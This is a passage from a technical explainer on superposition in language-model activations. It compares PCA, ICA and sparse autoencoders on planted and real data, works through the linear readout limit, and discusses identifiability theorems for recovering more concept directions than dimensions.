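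κ₄(u·x) = κ₄(s₁)(u·a₁)⁴ + … + κ₄(sₙ)(u·aₙ)⁴.

Suppose that all three concepts have excess kurtosis κ, and let u be at angle θ. Then

κ₄(u·x) = κ·[cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ − 240°)] = (9/8)κ.

The bracket equals 9/8 for every θ. Dividing it by the squared variance, 1.5², gives an excess kurtosis of κ/2 in every direction, including the concepts' directions. An ICA program that maximizes kurtosis therefore can't distinguish the concepts' directions from any others, and neither can PCA.

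FastICA with log cosh does distinguish directions slightly, because log cosh also depends on higher-order cumulants. Suppose each coefficient is zero in 90% of inputs and otherwise has a fixed size and a random sign. After whitening, the average of log cosh is 0.307 along a concept, 0.299 along a contrast between two concepts, such as s₁ − s₃, and 0.375 for a Gaussian. The contrast is the least Gaussian direction, so a program that finds one component at a time would select this mixture over any concept. Its second component, perpendicular to the first, would then match the remaining concept. If the program updates both components together, the difference nearly disappears, because the two averages add up to 0.606 for this pair and 0.607 for the perpendicular pair furthest from it.

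When the variances are unequal, PCA returns definite components. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the covariance matrix is [4.5, 0; 0, 1.5]. The first component is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction of the first concept. The second is (0, 1), and its coefficient is 0.87(s₂ − s₃), a scaled difference between the other two concepts. Someone labelling this component would find inputs with the second concept at one end and inputs with the third at the other. They might reasonably conclude that the network represents a single scale, although the two concepts are independent and can occur together.

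ICA gives the same two components as PCA if all three concepts have the same excess kurtosis κ. The first component has an excess kurtosis of 0.80κ and the second 0.50κ, and no other rotation of the whitened data has a larger total. So agreement between PCA and ICA isn't evidence that the components are concepts.

ICA cannot match two of the three concepts, whatever the concepts' variances. To match two, it would need their directions to be perpendicular after whitening. The three concepts' contributions to the whitened covariance add up to the identity matrix, so if two directions were perpendicular, the third would have to lie along one of them. This is impossible because the three directions are all different.

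### How much a linear readout can recover

Knowing the three directions wouldn't solve the problem for a linear method. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. For equal variances, the best linear estimate of a coefficient is

(2/3)·aᵢ·x = sᵢ − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3.

It gives each coefficient minus the average of all three, and explains two-thirds of each coefficient's variance.

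A nonlinear method can recover the coefficients exactly if none are negative and at most two of the three concepts are active. Any two solutions differ by the same amount in all three coefficients. A solution that meets both conditions has at least one zero. Raising all three coefficients equally would remove every zero, and lowering them would make at least one negative, so only one solution meets the conditions. Subtracting the smallest of the three linear estimates from each estimate gives that solution.

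For s = (2, 1, 0), the linear estimates are 1, 0 and −1, and subtracting −1 from each recovers 2, 1 and 0. A simpler rule is to project onto each direction and replace negative values with zero. This is exact when a single concept is active, but here it gives 1.5, 0 and 0, missing the second concept. Both rules require non-negative coefficients. If coefficients could be negative, s = (1, 1, 0) and s = (0, 0, −1) would give the same activation.

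The two-thirds is a case of a general limit. Take the d components from PCA and rescale their coefficients to variance 1. Each rescaled coefficient is a weighted sum of the concepts' coefficients. If these are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between a component and a concept is the share of the component's variance that comes from that concept, so each component's squared correlations add up to 1. The components are also uncorrelated with each other. The best linear estimate of a concept therefore explains a share of its variance equal to the sum of its squared correlations with all d components. Write Rⱼ² for this share. Adding up the whole table of squared correlations gives

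R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² = d.

In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the table is:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 8/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1 |
| Second component | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best linear readout, Rⱼ² | 8/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 2 |

On average, a linear readout explains d/n of a concept's variance. The explained fractions sum to d over all n concepts, and the directions, variances and sparsity can affect only how that sum is divided. The readout explains a larger fraction for a concept with a large variance, such as the first concept here. At most d/0.9 concepts can have 90% of their variance explained, which is 853 for a layer with 768 dimensions. This limit assumes that the coefficients are uncorrelated. If two concepts always occur together with the same strength, one number describes both, and the sum can exceed d.

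With 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, the average share is 4.7%. Projecting onto each concept's own direction without rescaling gives a much larger error than this suggests. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible and the coefficients have equal variance, the formulas in Shi and colleagues' survey give a mean squared error of (n − d)/d, or about 20, times that variance. Always guessing the average coefficient would give a smaller error. Multiplying the projection by d/n reduces the error to 95% of the variance.

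Although the explained share is only 4.7%, the activation may still contain the information needed to recover the other 95%. Klindt and colleagues explain this using compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. A nonlinear method can recover K active concepts out of n if d is larger than roughly K·log(n/K). For 82 active concepts out of 16,384, this threshold is about 430, ignoring a constant factor, so 768 dimensions might be enough. However, the theory assumes that the concepts' directions are already known.

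### Why ICA can still find some concepts

ICA can find a concept's direction even when the projection onto that direction is a poor guide to whether the concept is on. Suppose 16,384 concepts have random directions in 768 dimensions, and each is independently on, with strength 1, in a fraction p of inputs and off otherwise.

When p = 0.5%, each coefficient has a variance of about 0.0050 and a fourth-order cumulant of about 0.0048. The other 16,383 concepts add interference along a concept's direction. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/768, so the interference has a variance of 16,383 × 0.0050/768 ≈ 0.106, over twenty times the variance of the concept's own coefficient.

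The fourth-order cumulant depends on the fourth power of the overlap, which averages about 3/768², so all the other concepts together add just 8% to the concept's own cumulant. The excess kurtosis is about 0.42 along the concept's direction, about twelve times the 0.036 along a random direction, while the variance is almost the same along both.

| Inputs containing a given concept | Concepts active at once | Linearly explained variance | Strength ÷ typical interference | Excess kurtosis along a concept | Excess kurtosis along a random direction |
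|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 819 | 4.7% | 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.5% | 82 | 4.7% | 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.036 |
| 0.05% | 8 | 4.7% | 9.7 | 4.3 | 0.36 |

Sparsity doesn't change the linearly explained share, but it makes the concepts much easier to detect. In the last row, an active concept is nearly ten times as strong as the typical interference, so a threshold on the projection could identify almost every input that contains it. The linear estimate still explains so little because it also fluctuates on the 99.95% of inputs without the concept.

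The ratio between the last two columns is about twelve in every row. When n is much larger than d, the ratio is roughly 1 + d²/(3n), so it depends on the number of concepts and dimensions but hardly on p. For d = 768, concept directions stop standing out once n is well above d²/3, which is about 200,000.

Even well below that number, three things limit what ICA can find.

**Perpendicular components.** ICA's components must be perpendicular after whitening, but 768 random concept directions are not. The closest perpendicular set has an average cosine of about 0.85 with them, an error of roughly 32°. ICA could do somewhat better by finding concepts that are closer to perpendicular. If it finds components one at a time, the early ones can be accurate, but each later one must be perpendicular to all those before it. After 384 components, a typical remaining concept has a cosine of only about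 0.7 with even the closest direction still allowed, and the excess kurtosis available in the allowed directions has fallen from 0.42 to about 0.14. So ICA might find a few hundred of the 16,384 concepts well, and the rest of its components would be mixtures of concepts.

With a million activations, sampling noise from a single activation can create a false excess kurtosis of about 0.6, which is larger than the 0.42 along a real concept. With ten million activations, the false excess kurtosis would fall to about 0.06.

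**Rarity.** Without interference, a rarer concept always has a higher excess kurtosis. With interference, this stops being true. Take a concept that is five times as strong as the typical interference when active, and suppose that the interference is Gaussian:

| Inputs containing the concept | Excess kurtosis without interference | Excess kurtosis with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 3.7 |
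| 0.1% | 995 | 0.59 |
| 0.01% | 9,995 | 0.06 |

A very rare concept adds so little to the variance along its direction that the Gaussian interference hides the concept's long tail. In superposition, ICA is therefore more likely to find concepts that are strong compared with the interference and not extremely rare.

Concepts in real activations are not all equally strong and equally common. Liu and Han's component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298. If the word makes up about one token in a thousand, a concept for it would have to account for around 55% of the component's variance to produce that value. In the example with 16,384 equal concepts, the corresponding share is under 5%. Some concepts in GPT-2 Small may therefore be much stronger than the interference, and ICA should find these first.

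### Small networks that learn superposition

The 120° arrangement also occurs in trained networks. The best-known experiments are in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of n artificial coefficients through a layer with fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. As Shi and colleagues describe the set-up, the layer's activation is x = As, and the network's output is

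ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training chooses A and b to minimize the squared error. The researchers could therefore read the concept directions directly from the trained weights. When the coefficients were sparse, the networks represented more concepts than the layer had dimensions.

The earlier example of two concepts sharing one dimension, x = s₁ − s₂, shows why superposition can reduce error when concepts are sparse. Suppose each concept is independently on with probability p. A network that stores only the first and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of p. Sharing fails only when both are on, so its error is 2p², which is lower whenever p is below ½. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the network that stores one concept could output the other's average instead of zero. Its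 error would then be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only for p below ⅓.

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each concept gets, using the formula

|aᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. For uncorrelated concepts of equal variance, this is the share of the variance along aᵢ that comes from concept i. It is ½ for two opposite concepts in one dimension, ⅔ for three concepts at 120° and ⅖ for five concepts pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The values add up to at most d, like the shares Rⱼ² above.

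When the concepts in the triangle or the pentagon are equally common and equally strong, the layer's activations have the same variance and the same kurtosis in every direction. PCA and kurtosis-based ICA therefore have no basis for preferring one direction over another.

Pairs of concepts that point in opposite directions are easier to find. If a layer consists of such pairs along perpendicular axes, ICA can find every axis, and each component has one concept at its positive end and another at its negative end. So d components can reveal up to 2d concepts, which is a good reason to look at both ends of a component before labelling it. Liu and Han label the two ends separately, although their audit of 150 components covered only the end with the strongest example.

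### Tests with thousands of planted concepts

To test methods at a more realistic scale than toy networks, researchers plant concepts, meaning they choose A and s themselves, compute the activations and check whether a method recovers the directions. This would be the natural way to test ICA in superposition, but the large tests so far have focused on SAEs, and no published experiment seems to have run ordinary ICA on planted directions that far outnumber the dimensions.

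The most detailed test is a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Its creators tried to make the concepts realistic:

- Some are much more common than others, with probabilities from 0.05% to 40%.
- 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies, in which a concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.
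- The remaining randomness includes weak correlations between concepts.
- The activations have an average length of 28, which matches a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 directions, on 200 million activations. They matched every SAE direction to the nearest planted one and used the F1 score to test whether it was active on the right inputs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most occurrences of a concept and raises few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts.

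The classifiers' success is consistent with the d/n limit because they only have to detect whether a concept is present, not measure its strength. An activation of length 28 in 768 dimensions has a typical size of about 1 along a random direction, while an active concept has a typical strength of 4 to 5, so a threshold can separate the two fairly well. But for a concept that is active with strength 4.5 in 1% of inputs, a linear estimate would explain only about a sixth of the variance in the concept's coefficient. Unlike the supervised classifiers, PCA and ICA have no labels, so they first have to find the concept's direction.

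In the benchmark, a concept with strength 5 in 40% of inputs has a variance of 6, while the variance along a typical direction is about 1. If PCA were run on the benchmark, its leading components should therefore be close to the few most common concepts, or to mixtures of them where they are correlated. Most of the 16,384 concepts have variances far below 1, so PCA would have little chance of isolating them.

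A method that rebuilds the activations well has not necessarily found the concepts, as one of the benchmark's results shows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the concepts overlapped more, and most SAEs explained less variance. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks its directions one after another, explained more, but its directions were further from the planted ones. It had learned to use the overlaps to rebuild the activations. PCA is an extreme case, because all d components together rebuild every activation perfectly, whether or not any of them is a concept.

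*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an even larger gap between the two measures. Its experiment planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings.

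ICA would probably do badly on these data. It could return at most 100 of the 3,200 directions. If the concepts were equally common and simply on or off, a concept's direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.28, only twice the 0.14 of a random direction. In the earlier example, the ratio was twelve. The TopK result shows that a method that looks for sparse combinations can succeed even when kurtosis differs little between concept directions and random ones.

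Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, compared PCA, SVD and ICA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on simulated gene counts. Schuster simulated the counts from hidden variables that stood for cell programs, cell types and differences between laboratory batches, trained an autoencoder on them, and then tried to recover the hidden variables from that autoencoder's activations. Single SAE directions correlated almost perfectly with the variables that directly determined the counts, but not with variables further back in the simulation. PCA, SVD and ICA recovered known variables about as well as the SAEs did.

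This is encouraging for the classical methods, especially since an SAE with thousands of directions has many more chances to contain a good match. However, Schuster put the known variables in the simulated data, not in the activations as directions. The autoencoder learned its own representation of them and could have left some out. Her result shows that the methods were similarly useful for finding known variables, but it doesn't test whether ICA would recover a known set of overlapping directions.

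That test would take little compute. SynthSAEBench is public and generates about 300,000 activations per second on one GPU, so a million take a few seconds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds useful reference points to the benchmark: a perfect detector that uses the true directions of the first 4,096 concepts, and deliberately broken SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. A fair comparison would score ICA both on how many of its 768 components match a planted concept and on how many of the 16,384 concepts it finds. Even with perfect components, ICA could match at most 4.7% of the concepts, or 9.4% if each component had a different concept at each end.

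## Checking whether a layer holds more concepts than dimensions

Nobody knows the number of concepts n or their directions in a trained network, unlike in artificial data where researchers planted the concepts. Shi and colleagues use a definition in which a set of concepts is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder recovers all their coefficients to within a chosen error. Applying this definition to a trained network requires a list of candidate concepts, estimates of their directions, an error limit and a type of decoder. The layer then holds more concepts than dimensions if the number of recovered concepts per dimension, which they call the packing degree, is above 1.

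Whether a layer counts as holding more concepts than dimensions can depend on the decoder. In the earlier example with two rare concepts in one dimension, x = s₁ − s₂, the packing degree is 2 for an unrestricted decoder but 0 for a linear decoder if the error limit is below half the variance. The checks that researchers run on language models provide only some of what is needed to compute the packing degree, so their evidence is indirect.

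### Why rank and effective dimension don't count concepts

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many concepts the layer represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) therefore rejects counting features with eigenvalues. It instead measures how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) spreads its activity over its dictionary entries, so the result depends on the quality of the SAE.

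A softer version of rank is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) defines it as

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. Making those m eigenvalues unequal lowers the ratio, so it never exceeds the rank.

Suppose n concepts have random unit-length directions and uncorrelated coefficients with variance 1. The numerator is then n², and the denominator is the sum of all squared overlaps, about n + n²/d. The effective dimension is therefore about nd/(n + d).

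| Concepts in 768 dimensions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 768, perpendicular | 768 |
| 768, random directions | 384 |
| 16,384, random directions | 734 |
| 1,000,000, random directions | 767 |

A million overlapping concepts and 768 perpendicular ones give almost the same flat spectrum. Explained variance can't distinguish them either, because both cases need about 690 components to explain 90% of the variance. One can't calculate the number of concepts, n, from the effective dimension, because unequal variances also lower it. In GPT-2, the effective dimension is about 1.06 because massive activations put 97% of the variance on one component.

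Researchers can count the concepts in a toy network because they know the concept directions, but nobody has such a list of directions for a language model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies the participation ratio to the lengths of the known directions instead of to eigenvalues. If k directions have equal length and the others have length zero, the ratio is k, which can exceed the width of the layer.

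Some measures cannot exceed d, even when the concepts' directions are known. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes 3,200 training runs of toy networks with 1,024 concepts and widths from 16 to 512. The shares of a dimension that the concepts received added up to approximately the width of the layer. The networks had therefore used all their dimensions, but this total can't show how many concepts a layer holds, because a few concepts with a whole dimension each would give the same total as many with small shares.

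### Curved concepts

The number of dimensions can also overstate the number of concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that mainly varied one property, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week, and ran PCA on the activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The days formed a loop, and the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along another dimension.

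PCA can produce smooth curves from data that contain no concept, so the plots alone are weak evidence. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from the average for one value, such as "Wednesday", to the average for another, such as "Thursday". The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses the curve.

An extension of the additive model lets concept i occupy kᵢ dimensions instead of one. Superposition then begins when k₁ + k₂ + … exceeds d, the number of dimensions in the layer. For example, a concept represented as a loop occupies a plane, so it takes two dimensions. In a layer with 768 dimensions, 300 loops could lie in separate planes, and PCA would return 600 components for 300 concepts. 400 loops would need 800 dimensions, so their planes would have to overlap even though there are fewer concepts than dimensions.

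The count also depends on what one calls a concept. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are 51° apart and have an overlap of 0.62. Counting each day as a concept gives seven concepts in two dimensions, which looks like superposition. But the day of the week can also be treated as one curved concept, and then there are fewer concepts than dimensions. Either way, the overlaps do little harm if a prompt mentions only one day.

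### Comparing reconstructions with equally many coefficients

If activations are sparse sums of more than d directions, an overcomplete dictionary should describe each activation with fewer coefficients than principal components need. Delisle and Tan compared three reconstructions, each with 64 coefficients per token:

- **Fixed PCA** uses the same 64 components for every token.
- **Adaptive PCA** uses the 64 components with the largest coefficients on that token.
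- **The SAE** uses up to 64 entries from a dictionary of 4d directions, which is 3,072 for GPT-2.

The activations come from a middle layer of each model, and the analysis ignores the first component, which massive activations dominate. The table gives the fraction of the remaining variance that each method failed to explain.

| Model | d | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
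| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The SAE left the least variance unexplained in every model. The comparison slightly favours PCA, because the SAE had to use some of its 64 coefficients on the first component. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training, the SAE's unexplained variance fell from 0.32 to 0.21 in Qwen-2.5-7B but changed little in the other models. They scored all the methods on activations from the SAE's training set, but the SAE left about as little variance unexplained on new text (0.14 for GPT-2), so memorization doesn't explain the result.

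The drop from fixed to adaptive PCA shows that different tokens use different components. The further drop to the SAE shows that the activations have a sparse structure that principal components miss, but it doesn't show that this structure has more than d directions.

PCA doesn't look for sparse coefficients, so it can be a poor basis even without superposition. Suppose a layer has 768 perpendicular concepts with equal variance, and 64 of them are active on each token. Then 64 coefficients along the concept directions rebuild each activation exactly. But because the variances are equal, PCA returns an arbitrary rotation of those directions, and the coefficients along the rotated directions are close to Gaussian. Keeping the 64 largest PCA coefficients on each token leaves about 61% of the variance unexplained, and keeping the same 64 components for every token leaves 92%. So a layer with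 no superposition could produce a larger gap than GPT-2 does.

A fairer opponent would be the perpendicular basis that is best for sparse coding. One can look for it by starting with any perpendicular directions as the columns of a matrix Q and repeating two steps:

1. Compute the coefficients XQ, keep the 64 largest in each row and set the rest to zero. Call the result S.
2. Take the SVD of XᵀS, which gives UΣVᵀ, and replace Q with UVᵀ. This is the perpendicular basis that best rebuilds X from S.

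If an SAE still did much better, the concepts' directions would probably not be perpendicular. But the layer could still hold only d concepts, so the comparison should also include a dictionary of d directions that need not be perpendicular. Delisle and Tan's comparison has neither control.

On GPT-2, the SAE's median unexplained variance over ten runs was 0.176 with 1,536 dictionary entries, 0.149 with 3,072 and 0.131 with 6,144. One would expect this decrease if the layer had thousands of concepts, but a larger dictionary also offers more combinations of 64 entries, which can reduce the error even on data without any concepts. Recording which 64 entries are active takes about 444 bits with 3,072 entries, compared with about 313 bits for 767 principal components, a difference of about two bits per coefficient.

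### How well random dictionaries do

To find out how much of an SAE's performance comes from its size, one can train it without letting it learn its directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports this test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 dictionary entries for 2,304 dimensions. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the part of the SAE that chooses coefficients. A looser baseline let each direction move but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

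With about 160 entries active per token, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the looser baseline 79%, and fixed random directions 58%. So an overcomplete dictionary can explain more than half the variance even if none of its directions is a concept. All three percentages may also overstate how well the dictionaries reconstruct the activations. Delisle and Tan found that the first component alone holds 78% of the variance in the next layer of this model, so unless the researchers left out the massive activations, the scores are weak evidence of how well the dictionaries reconstruct everything outside that component.

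The looser baseline also came close to trained SAEs on other tests:

- When a language model described what an entry responds to, the descriptions predicted its activity with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.
- Classifiers that used only the best single entry for a concept scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.
- On a test of changing one fact about a subject without changing others, the baseline scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

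These results don't mean that random directions are as good as learned ones. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting value, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fully fixed directions did worse than trained SAEs at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74), but matched them at detecting concepts from one entry in at least one setting (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

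The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. A trained dictionary can have more than d entries, most with sensible descriptions, even if the layer doesn't have more than d concepts.

### Probing for known concepts

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. If probes worked for more than d unrelated concepts in the same layer, that would be more direct evidence of superposition than a reconstruction score. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, this test would need at least 769 labelled concepts.

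The concepts have to be unrelated because probes can read many derived properties from a few dimensions. Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions has 20 perpendicular concepts that are each 0 or 1. A probe for "both A and B" only has to check whether s_A + s_B exceeds 1.5, so probes for all 190 pairs would be perfect, even though the layer has no more concepts than dimensions. Fitting one regression that predicts the activation from all the labels together reveals this. The 20 original concepts get their true directions, while the pairs get vectors of length zero because they add nothing to the prediction beyond the concepts they combine.

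Such a regression also gives writing directions, which are the ones to compare for overlap, whereas a probe's weights are a reading direction.

Shi and colleagues point out that a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that the concept is absent, since a nonlinear decoder may still recover it.

Measuring overlaps among the concepts one has found reveals surprisingly little about how many others there are. If directions are random, the typical overlap of two concepts is 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions, whether the layer has a thousand concepts or a billion. Only each concept's *largest* overlap with any other depends on n. It grows roughly like √(2·ln n/d), so even enormous numbers of concepts have a small effect:

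| Concepts | Dimensions | Typical largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.14 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.08 |

Ten trillion concepts is a generous upper limit, roughly one for every token in a large model's training text. That many concepts would still overlap less in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B than 16,384 concepts do in 768 dimensions. These figures assume that concepts have random directions, but training could spread unrelated concepts further apart or place related ones closer together.

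A few hundred probes will probably not include the concept that overlaps most with a given one, so the measured overlaps will only be typical ones. Small overlaps are therefore not evidence against superposition. Large overlaps are more likely to come from related meanings, as with the days of the week, than from a shortage of dimensions.

### Enlarging the dictionary

The other approach is to train SAEs of increasing size and see whether the additional entries are new concepts. They often aren't. A small SAE may have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for full stops, commas and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting.

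Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to separate new entries from variants of old ones, which they call SAE stitching:

1. For each entry in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine with any entry in the smaller SAE.
2. If this is below a threshold, treat the entry as new and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, treat it as a variant. Swap it and any related variants for the matching entries in the smaller SAE.
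4. Measure the reconstruction error after each change.

They chose a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small by adding entries one at a time and checking which reduced the error. Adding an entry below the threshold tended to reduce the error, while adding one above it tended to increase the error because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

Their smallest SAE for GPT-2 Small had 768 entries, one per dimension. Adding new entries from an SAE with 1,536 reduced the error on average, and so did each further doubling up to 12,288. The smaller SAEs had therefore missed some information, rather than just describing it more coarsely. This fits superposition, but an SAE needs two entries for a concept whose coefficient can be positive or negative, so even 768 perpendicular concepts could fill 1,536 entries.

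Larger SAEs also learn entries for combinations of concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training rewards having few active entries, so it favours the nine combinations even though there are only six concepts. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that an entry for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

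Such combinations can be counted as new concepts under the cosine threshold. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, below the limit of 0.7. Checking each entry's effect on the error also helps, because adding a mere combination should increase the error.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's entries represent new concepts. Adding 3,072 entries to an SAE that already has 3,072 would then add only about 2,000 concepts. In a larger SAE, an entry for a general concept can also stop responding in cases that a more specialized entry covers, which researchers call absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries. Reconstruction and the accuracy of descriptions generally improved with size, but absorption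 got worse for every type of SAE tested. It got only slightly worse for the Matryoshka type, which learns general and specialized entries at several levels.

Curved concepts also inflate the count. Bhalla and colleagues show that an SAE can represent a loop or surface with a small group of entries that are active together, or with many entries that each respond to a small part of it. They found that trained SAEs mix the two. Different training runs can also divide the same curve differently, which may be one reason SAEs trained on the same data learn different entries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping entries by whether they tend to be active on the same inputs or on different ones, and treating each group as one object.

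A dictionary can also miss concepts, so its size isn't an upper limit either. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gave its 3,200 planted concepts realistic differences in frequency, the best type of SAE recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

Counting only entries that recur across training runs removes some that arose by chance. In Delisle and Tan's ten runs on GPT-2, about 2,860 entries were active in a typical run, and 40% of them had a close match in another run. That is roughly 1,150 reproducible directions, more than the layer's 768 dimensions. This is consistent with superposition in GPT-2 but doesn't establish it, because 768 concepts with two signs could produce 1,536 entries, and some of the matches may be splits or combinations that recur.

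## Recovering more directions than dimensions

When concepts outnumber dimensions, it may still be possible to find their directions, though recovering each concept's strength takes a further assumption, such as sparsity. Wang and Seigal point out that the mixing matrix A, whose columns are the concepts' directions, can remain recoverable when the coefficients are not. A is the same for every input, so a million activations together can reveal far more about it than any one of them.

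### When the data determine the directions

Comon's theorem requires a square mixing matrix. In 2004, Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen proved a version that drops this requirement and sets no upper limit on n. If the coefficients are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, exactly when no two columns are collinear.

The three concepts at 120° in a plane meet these conditions, although their activations have the same variance and the same kurtosis in every direction. The information that distinguishes the directions is in other cumulants. For independent concepts, the cumulant of order m along a unit vector u is

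κₘ(u·x) = κₘ(s₁)(u·a₁)ᵐ + … + κₘ(sₙ)(u·aₙ)ᵐ.

If the three concepts have equal cumulants κₘ and u is at angle θ, the sum becomes:

| Order m | Cumulant along u, divided by κₘ | Largest at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (variance) | 3/2 | no particular angle |
| 3 (skewness) | (3/4)·cos 3θ | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| 4 (kurtosis) | 9/8 | no particular angle |
| 6 | (30 + 3·cos 6θ)/32 | 0°, 60°, 120°, … |

The third-order cumulant peaks exactly at the three concept directions. It is zero for coefficients distributed symmetrically around zero, but not for a rare concept that is either on or off. The usual ICA programs don't use this information because they rely on kurtosis or log cosh, which treat positive and negative values alike. For symmetric coefficients, the sixth-order cumulant is still largest along the three lines, though it varies only between 0.84 and 1.03 times κ₆.

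The theorem assumes unlimited data. Sixth powers magnify outliers even more than fourth powers do, so estimating such a small variation would take a very large sample.

### What one Gaussian concept changes

A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so a Gaussian concept contributes only to the covariance matrix. With two Gaussian concepts, the data never determine all of A, just as in the square case. Wang and Seigal proved that with exactly one, A is identifiable if and only if no linear combination of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ equals bbᵀ for any new direction b.

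Their smallest counterexample has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let s₁ and s₂ be non-Gaussian and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussians, all independent. Here are two descriptions of the same data:

| | Coefficient on (1, 0) | Coefficient on (0, 1) | Gaussian concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | s₁ | s₂ − r₁ + r₂ | r₁ + r₂ on (1, 1) |
| Second | s₁ + r₁ | s₂ | r₂ on (1, 2) |

Multiplying out either row gives x = (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂). The coefficients in each row are independent. In the first row this holds because r₂ − r₁ and r₁ + r₂ are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated sums of independent Gaussians are independent. So no amount of data can show whether the Gaussian concept lies at 45° or at 63°. The condition fails because

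−a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ = [1, 2; 2, 4] = bbᵀ, with b = (1, 2).

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has only three distinct entries, so any three directions in a plane, no two of them collinear, can produce every such bbᵀ. Wang and Seigal proved that in d dimensions, generic directions, which include randomly drawn ones, meet the condition for up to d(d − 1)/2 concepts. For d = 768, that limit is 294,528 concepts, and the condition fails with even one more.

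This limit puts only the Gaussian concept's direction in doubt, since both rows of the table contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). Wang and Seigal quote an older theorem that the data determine the directions of all the non-Gaussian concepts, however many Gaussian ones are mixed in with them. Rare concepts are strongly non-Gaussian, so the theory allows a network to have any number of them. The assumption that concepts are independent is a much bigger concern for language models, because concepts such as "French" and "Paris" violate it.

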